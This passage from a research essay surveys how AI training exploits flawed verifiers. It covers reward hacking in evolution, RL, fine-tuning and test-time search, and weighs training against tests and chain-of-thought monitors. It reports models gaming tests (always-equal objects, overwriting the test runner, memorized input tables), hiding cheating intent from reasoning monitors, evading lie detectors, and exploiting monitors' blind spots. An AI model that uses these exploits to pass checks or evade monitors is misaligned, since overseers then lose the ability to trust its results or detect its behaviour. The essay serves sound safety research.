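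Selection alone can find exploits even without a language model. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects cases from simulations in which random mutation and selection produced virtual creatures. One simulator used larger time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Creatures evolved to have only a few cells, and the large steps let them exploit errors in the physics. Another simulator was accurate for typical motion but made errors when body parts moved very fast, and creatures evolved to twitch. After the programmers fixed this simulator, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

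*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one hacked program with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents in a population and take over the search. Its system, Vesper, has a separate agent read each program that passes evaluation and bars suspected hacks from becoming parents. Deleting a hacked program leaves nothing in the generator, but an exploit in a model's weights is harder to remove. Beigi and colleagues' repaired model retained its exploits and soon returned to them.

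### The same budget in four places

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared four of the storage places directly. They built simulated rule systems, including 32 based on real regulations from before regulators closed known loopholes. A model with 30 billion parameters proposed strategies for scoring well under the rules. With prompting and reinforcement learning, the researchers added a rule against each loophole found, so the model had to look for others. Best-of-n got no such feedback. All four methods used the same number of outputs, and these are the shares of known loopholes they found:

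| Where the influence was stored | Real regulations | Invented regulations | Invented regulations moved to fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (best-of-n) | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Prompt | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Population | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| Weights | 61% | 52% | 52% |

Training found the most loopholes in real regulations, but best-of-n found the most in the fictional worlds. Methods that stored more of the verifier's influence did not consistently find more loopholes. However, these results measure how many different loopholes each method finds, not how common any one exploit becomes, which is the main danger of training.

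Training also improved the model's ability to find loopholes in regulations it hadn't been trained on. Models trained only on the real regulations found more loopholes in the two invented sets than models trained on those sets. The best one scored more than 15 percentage points higher on both.

### Fine-tuning on accepted outputs

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the generator writes several outputs per task, and the developer discards those the verifier rejects and trains the generator to imitate the rest. Repeating this cycle is called expert iteration. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) describes expert iteration as the dominant way to train theorem provers. GRPO and similar methods also train on the rejected outputs, giving them negative advantages.

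For one small update on a single task, the two methods differ little. Probabilities add up to 1, so making accepted outputs more likely also makes rejected ones less likely. On average, both methods start in the same direction, but they end up in different places. A model that imitates its accepted outputs perfectly becomes the filtered model after one round. In the running example, it would pass every test, and 9.1% of its outputs would be errors that the verifier accepts. The verifier would reject nothing in the next round, so the model would not change.

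Reinforcement learning keeps increasing the share of whichever kind of accepted output is more common. In the simplest one-task case, it therefore drove the hacked share close to zero on the easier task and close to 100% on the harder one. Perfect imitation would leave both shares unchanged.

Real datasets are small, so chance affects the results. A developer who keeps 10 accepted programs for the easier task has a nearly 40% chance of getting no errors among them. A model that copied those 10 exactly would never make that error on the task again. In other samples, errors are overrepresented and become more common. After enough rounds, each task is left with only correct programs or only errors, much as random drift eliminates gene variants in small populations. The average error rate over many such tasks stays at 9.1%, because about that share of them end up with only errors.

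Imitation data also omit the verifier's rejections. If a trick passes on one task and fails on 20, the dataset contains only the success. Training on correct programs for those 20 tasks makes the trick less likely on them, but reinforcement learning would also penalize each failure directly.

Fine-tuning on accepted outputs can therefore preserve an exploit without making it much more common. This fits Khalifa and colleagues' results on Countdown, where models trained to imitate a few cheating examples hardly cheated until reinforcement learning began. Exploits spread more easily when developers keep only the highest-scoring outputs in each round, because selection then compounds across rounds, as it does in evolutionary search.

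Reinforcement learning can also fail to reinforce rare correct outputs. He et al. trained a prover with GRPO and found that training almost never raised the probability of the rarest correct proofs. When they gave common proofs a smaller reward and strengthened the KL penalty, the model solved 8,023 of 9,600 training problems, compared with 7,860 under ordinary GRPO. Giving rare outputs a relatively larger reward is useful when the verifier is reliable. If the verifier accepts some incorrect outputs, the larger reward would also go to rare exploits, which ordinary GRPO might not have reinforced.

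### Training on outputs with no exploits

Even a perfect filter may not make its outputs safe to train on. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems along with their tests, one of which was wrong. To pass all the tests, a program had to treat the wrong one as a special case. The experiment had four steps:

1. A prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that took special-casing. It did so in 28% of its outputs.
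2. The researchers drew 10 outputs per problem and selected ones without special-casing.
3. A language-model judge and a manual check removed any that remained, including two or three that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
4. They trained the model on these examples but left out the prompt that had encouraged cheating.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more often than the original. When the researchers left the prompt in, training on the same outputs reduced cheating.

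The likely explanation is the reasoning that came with the programs. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. The model learned to reason this way without being asked to, although every example ended in a proper solution. The researchers had not trained a model on the programs alone, which would be necessary to separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the programs.

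Traits can also pass between copies of the same model through data that look unrelated, so Azarbal and colleagues trained other models on the examples. GPT-4o cheated more after training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less. But every model cheated more than it did when trained with the prompt left in, so the effect did not depend entirely on the trained model being the one that generated the examples.

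The researchers report the effect only for this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think it almost certainly doesn't explain cheating by leading models. It still clearly shows how the two uses of a verifier differ, because a user who received the 146 filtered programs would have received no exploits, yet training on them made the model cheat more. Azarbal has since worked on the reverse method, which generates outputs with a prompt that discourages misbehavior and trains on them with a more permissive prompt.

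### Training for a single problem

Some systems train a model on one problem and don't use the trained version afterward. AlphaProof did this for its hardest problems. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) presents TTT-Discover, a system built around this idea. It runs 50 training steps on GPT-OSS-120B, with 512 attempts per step, for about $500 per problem. Many attempts start from a stored earlier solution, as in AlphaEvolve. The system returns the best solution found at any point, so the model's average performance doesn't matter.

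One problem was to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the two kinds of storage separately, with the same number of attempts. These are the running times of the best programs, in microseconds:

| | Every attempt starts from scratch | Attempts build on stored solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stay fixed | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Weights change | 5,274 | 1,203 |

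The best human program took 1,371. Training alone barely helped, stored solutions alone helped a great deal, and only the combination beat the human record. These results come from one problem with one run per setting, but they show that a verifier can influence results more through a population of stored solutions than through the model's weights.

TTT-Discover's training objective favors the highest scores over a good average, so if one attempt found a flaw in the scoring, training would strongly reinforce exploiting it. The model would learn the exploit only in a small set of added weights, which the developers can delete after the run. A related system, described in *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), trains only a small model that suggests changes and doesn't alter the larger model that writes the solutions.

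Deleting the weights does not help if the winning solution is itself an exploit, but experts can examine that solution because there is only one per problem. The organizers of the GPU competition reviewed the winning program and noted that it stored some numbers at lower precision. The rules allowed this, but it could cause numerical problems in full-scale use. Developers also lose the benefit of deletion if they add solutions from the run to a later model's training data.

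### Frozen generators that were trained earlier

The case for filtering depends on the generator rarely writing exploits. Filtering doesn't change the generator's weights, so the generator keeps writing exploits at whatever rate it did before. Suppose one company trains the running example's generator until it produces 18% correct programs, 2% honest mistakes and 10% exploits, and another company then filters its outputs with similar tests. A third of the accepted outputs are exploits, compared with one in 2,200 for the original generator, even though the second company did no training.

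Li and colleagues divide earlier research into studies where models inherit hacking from the base model and studies where training amplifies it. The same model can appear in both groups, because developers often start from a model that another developer has already trained.

The earlier training matters more if the old and new verifiers share flaws. For example, an object that compares equal to anything can defeat many test suites, but a habit of listing trains won't help a model pass unit tests. The loophole finders that Liu and colleagues trained had a more general skill, which carried over to rules they had never seen. GPT-5 nano often listed trains even though Helff and colleagues had not trained it on their checker, and we can't tell where the habit came from. We also can't tell whether the language model in AlphaEvolve learned the redefined list from earlier training, read about it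 or worked it out during the search.

A developer can check for a high exploit rate without knowing the generator's history. If a third of accepted outputs are exploits, someone who carefully reads 20 accepted outputs has a 99.97% chance of finding at least one exploit. At the original rate of one in 2,200, they could read 200 and still find none about 91% of the time.

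## Which checks to train on and which to hold back

Reading a sample of accepted outputs is a second check alongside the verifier. Most developers have several checks, such as tests, a judge and a few expert reviewers, and must decide which to use for the reward. They can hold back the others for validation, which filters whole models instead of single outputs by testing each finished model and discarding it if it fails.

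### The argument for holding a test back

In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott argued that validating with a test is very different from training on it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay on this choice, retells the argument. Suppose developers have a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues what its developers intend. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass. If they tried 1,000 ideas, the results would be:

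| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained | 100 | 900 |
| Models that pass | 90 | 90 |

Developers who try ideas at random until a model passes therefore have a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned one. Since 18% of models pass, they need five or six attempts on average.

Now suppose they also penalize the model during training for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to evade, so a small change in the weights would let a misaligned model pass while staying misaligned. Training makes that change, so nearly every model passes and the chance of alignment stays near 10%. The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but the 10% is MacDermott's best guess about where training would lead.

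MacDermott compares this to giving a prize to someone who speaks French. If you stop strangers and ask them to translate a sentence, most of those who can will speak French. But if you advertise the prize and the sentence in advance, people will look up the translation.

MacDermott concedes that the advantage shrinks with worse numbers. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the odds that a passing model is aligned are 2 to 99, or about 2%.

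A commenter raised another problem, which is that the ideas may succeed or fail together. Take the extreme case, with a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. The chance that a passing model is aligned then depends on how many models failed before it:

| First pass comes on | Chance that the model is aligned |
|---|---|
| 1st attempt | 50% |
| 2nd attempt | 10% |
| 3rd attempt | 1.2% |

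Developers who keep trying options from their list until one passes the test end up with an aligned model 10% of the time, no better than if they had trained on the test. To benefit from the test, they have to treat repeated failures as evidence that the whole list is bad.

### When training on the test is better

One reply to MacDermott denies that either policy is always right. It starts from the same rule:

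odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

In MacDermott's example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test, and aligned models are 9 times as likely to pass as misaligned ones, so a model that passes has even odds of being aligned. Training on the test can change both the starting odds and this ratio. If it makes every model pass, the ratio falls to 1 and the test becomes useless as a check. But if the same training raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developers still do better than the 50% they would get by holding the test back. If it raises the share only to 30%, they do worse.

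Timing is one reason the share might rise. If a model's values settle before it can fake the test, early training on the test could shape those values permanently. The same training later might only teach a capable model to pass. A badly chosen test could even lower the share. For example, a penalty for admitting mistakes would favor models that conceal them.

In the reply's example, each training run costs $10 billion, so a company might be willing to discard only a few. The reply recommends using a good test on cheap trial runs to learn which training ideas are bad, and argues that this works better than resampling from an unchanged list of ideas.

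Whether to train on a particular test depends mainly on how much doing so improves the model compared with how much it makes the test less reliable. Nobody has measured these quantities for alignment in general, so the numbers on both sides are illustrative, though researchers have measured something close to them for cheating on programming tasks.

### How retries use up a held-back test

A held-back test also weakens with use. Suppose every idea on the list produces a misaligned model, and each model independently has a 10% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 65% after 10 attempts (1 − 0.9^10) and 88% after 20. Given enough attempts, a misaligned model will pass even if no model was trained on the test.

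A held-back check becomes unreliable faster if developers use each result to decide what to try next. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, compares the guarantees for *k* models scored on the same *n* test cases. If developers choose all the models in advance, the scores can differ from the models' true performance by about √(ln *k* / *n*), leaving out constants. If each choice depends on earlier scores, the worst-case error is about √(*k*/*n*). With 1,000 test cases and 100 models, these formulas give about 7 and 32 percentage points, respectively.

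The worst case requires someone to exploit the scores very efficiently, and results in practice vary. On the competition site Kaggle, entrants repeatedly see their scores on one test set and then receive a final score on another. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reports that comparing the two often reveals significant overfitting to the reused set. But *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that researchers who built new test sets for standard image-recognition benchmarks found little or no overfitting from years of reuse. Models that did better on an old set also did better on its replacement.

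Developers can keep hidden tests useful for longer by limiting what each result reveals. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives an algorithm that provably avoids overfitting while checking many models chosen using earlier test results. Developers can also use up hidden tests deliberately to improve an agent. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes a method that, in production use, moves any hidden test the agent fails into the visible set and then rebuilds the agent. This helps repair the agent, but a test that has guided a repair no longer measures how the agent handles unseen cases, so developers need a new hidden test to replace it.

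### Training against a monitor

A monitor is a check that looks for signs of cheating, often in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and penalized it whenever a monitor found cheating in its chain of thought. As *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts, the model kept cheating but learned not to make it obvious in its reasoning, so the developers lost a way of detecting the cheating.

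Josh Levy pointed out that this monitor could read the model's reasoning but not its edits or commands. Hiding the intent was therefore easier than giving up the exploit. If the monitor had seen the edits and commands too, solving the task honestly might have been easier. Baker and colleagues had deliberately left the actions out to study pressure on the reasoning alone.

Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that training makes reasoning harder to monitor when the reward for the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the result, as when cheating earns points but mentioning it loses them. Hiding the reasoning from the monitor during training may not prevent this, though. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that a model trained only to produce safe-looking outputs can also start to produce safe-looking reasoning.

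The monitor's strength also matters. The research organization FAR used reinforcement learning to train models against lie detectors. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, models mostly became honest and lied less than 25% of the time.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, found a similar contrast when they trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems, using a prompt that allowed shortcuts. A monitor gave each program a suspicion score from 0 to 1, based on the model's internal activity as it wrote. A program earned 1 point for passing the visible tests, minus the suspicion score times a penalty weight. Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of passing programs were cheats. With a weight of 2 or 10, 1% to 5% were cheats, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%.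 A weight of 0.5 failed because a cheat with a suspicion score of 1 still earned 0.5 points, more than an honest failure.

The developers also tried a simpler monitor that used only the program's text. Given a cheating program and an honest one, it initially gave the cheating one the higher suspicion score 96% of the time. By step 240 of training against it, that figure had fallen to 14%, and cheating had risen back to 46% of passing programs. The monitor of internal activity, which the developers had held back from training in that run, still flagged 96% of the cheats, so they could see that the text monitor had failed.

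The score from the monitor used in training can't show whether the model still cheats. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model six times with a penalty for settling on an answer early, which in their task was a sign of cheating. The median monitor score fell to zero in all six runs, but the share of outputs that passed the visible test and failed a hidden one was 9% to 16% in three runs and 88% to 94% in the other three. Runs that differed only in their random seed ended up in different groups.

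A third monitor from Zhou and Tao passed its checks before training but gave no useful signal during training, because the training software read the model's activity at a different point from the one where they had validated the monitor. Its score was near zero from the first step, and at least 95% of outputs in those runs passed the visible test but failed a hidden one.

*The Verification Horizon*, from Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), reports that penalizing suspicious behavior, such as looking up the published fix for a bug, cut passes involving such behavior from 28.6% to 0.6% of attempts across three benchmarks. Passes without it rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. But the team used the same monitor to penalize this behavior and to measure it, so some of the passes counted as clean may involve shortcuts the monitor missed. The team did update the monitor during training by having a reviewing agent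 search recent outputs for new shortcuts.

Developers can also accidentally train on a check they meant to hold back, which can make it unreliable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, advises companies to avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", other things being equal. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to the training signal and went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI also graded reasoning by accident, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains why an unchanged monitorability score might not show whether this did harm. If a model rarely mentioned misaligned goals, training could teach it to stop mentioning them without changing the average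 score. OpenAI staff told the reviewer they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons.

### Penalizing flagged outputs or dropping them

A monitor can either lower the reward of a flagged output, which is called a penalty, or drop the output from the update, which is called screening. Aria Wong, Josh Engels and Neel Nanda compared the two in *Steering RL Training* (2025). They trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems in which the model could replace the function that ran the tests. The model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of outputs before training, and cheated in about 79% after training with no monitor.

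Penalties worked better than screening. With a perfect monitor, cheating stayed at about zero under penalties but reached 0.9% under screening. The screen removed only programs that failed the real tests, so a program that solved the problem and also replaced the test function still earned its reward, and replacing the function became more common. Across all the monitors, cheating rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run.

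Less accurate monitors reduced programming skill more under both methods, because they also punished or discarded honest work. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties. Wong and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, which gave inconsistent protection.

A monitor's accuracy did not reliably predict whether cheating would break out. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, was right about 80% of the time during training, and its penalty eliminated cheating. An otherwise perfect monitor with 10% of its verdicts reversed at random allowed 15% cheating on average across three runs, all of it in one run. The penalty in that run was too weak, as with the random audits in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, so cheating earned 0.8 points on average and an honest failure only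 0.5.

In some runs, the model seems to have learned to exploit the monitor. When cheating emerged despite a probe or a judge, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over the run, and outputs shifted toward kinds that it graded inaccurately. There were too few of these runs to be sure of the cause.

### What each use demands of a check

| Use | What the check needs | How developers can find out |
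|---|---|---|
| Filtering outputs | A known error rate on the current generator | Grade a sample of accepted outputs, and repeat when the generator changes |
| Supplying the reward | No errors that training can find and exploit | Attack the check before training and keep attacking it during training |
| Validating a model | Errors unrelated to those of the reward | Keep its results out of training and use it sparingly |

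A check can meet one of these demands and fail another. A judge that is right about 95% of the generator's current outputs may be a good filter but a bad reward, because training can teach the generator to exploit the judge's errors. Expert reviewers are hard to fool but can't grade millions of outputs, so they suit validation better than training. *The Verification Horizon* describes the same trade-off. Unit tests are easy to run at scale and fairly robust but cover little of what users want, while judges cover more but are easier for a strong model to exploit.

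A held-back check can be more or less independent of the one used in training. Nanda expects that after training against a fixed probe, developers could probably fit a new one that still works. Refitting the probe throughout training would suppress the behavior more effectively, but might leave a model whose internal activity no probe can read. In a comment on Nanda's proposal, Bronson Schoen worried that companies would adopt such methods without any held-back detector they could trust.

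### A coding model with three checks

Suppose developers are training a model to write programs like the median function. They have visible tests that use only lists of odd length, hidden tests that also include even lengths, and a person who can read a few dozen programs:

| Program | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Human audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Pass | Pass | Accept |
| Returns the middle element | Pass | Fail | Reject |
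| Returns an object that equals anything | Pass | Pass | Reject |

The visible tests are the natural choice for the reward because they are fast enough to run on every output. Before training, the developers should try to exploit these tests and block any exploits they find, including the object that compares equal to everything.

The hidden tests are for validation, and they are most useful when they are a different kind of test from the visible ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the hidden tests combined them. Every model got nearly full marks on the visible tests, but many did far worse on the hidden ones. The largest gaps between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the program.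 Instead of a working compiler, one agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. Searching longer for a better program did not reliably close the gap.

A gap between the two scores doesn't prove that a model is cheating, as Khalifa and colleagues stress, since honest mistakes cause gaps too. A small gap doesn't prove that it is honest either. In the running example, training raised exploits from 0.01% to 10% of outputs. If the exploits are all always-equal objects and the mistakes all fail on even lengths, the scores are:

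| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pass visible tests | 22% | 30% |
| Pass hidden tests | 20% | 28% |
| Correct | 20% | 18% |

The gap stays at 2 percentage points and the hidden score improves because the hidden tests share the flaw that training exploited. The human audit doesn't have this flaw. After training, 36% of the programs that pass both sets of tests are exploits, so even a small sample will almost certainly include one. If the reviewer reads 100 of these programs and finds no exploits, the true share is probably below 3%.

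The developers can also use the hidden tests to filter programs before users see them. This does not weaken the tests as long as nobody trains on the programs that pass. If the developers use the audit to correct the reward during training, as Moya and colleagues did, they should keep a separate set of audits, preferably done by different people, and never use those results in training.
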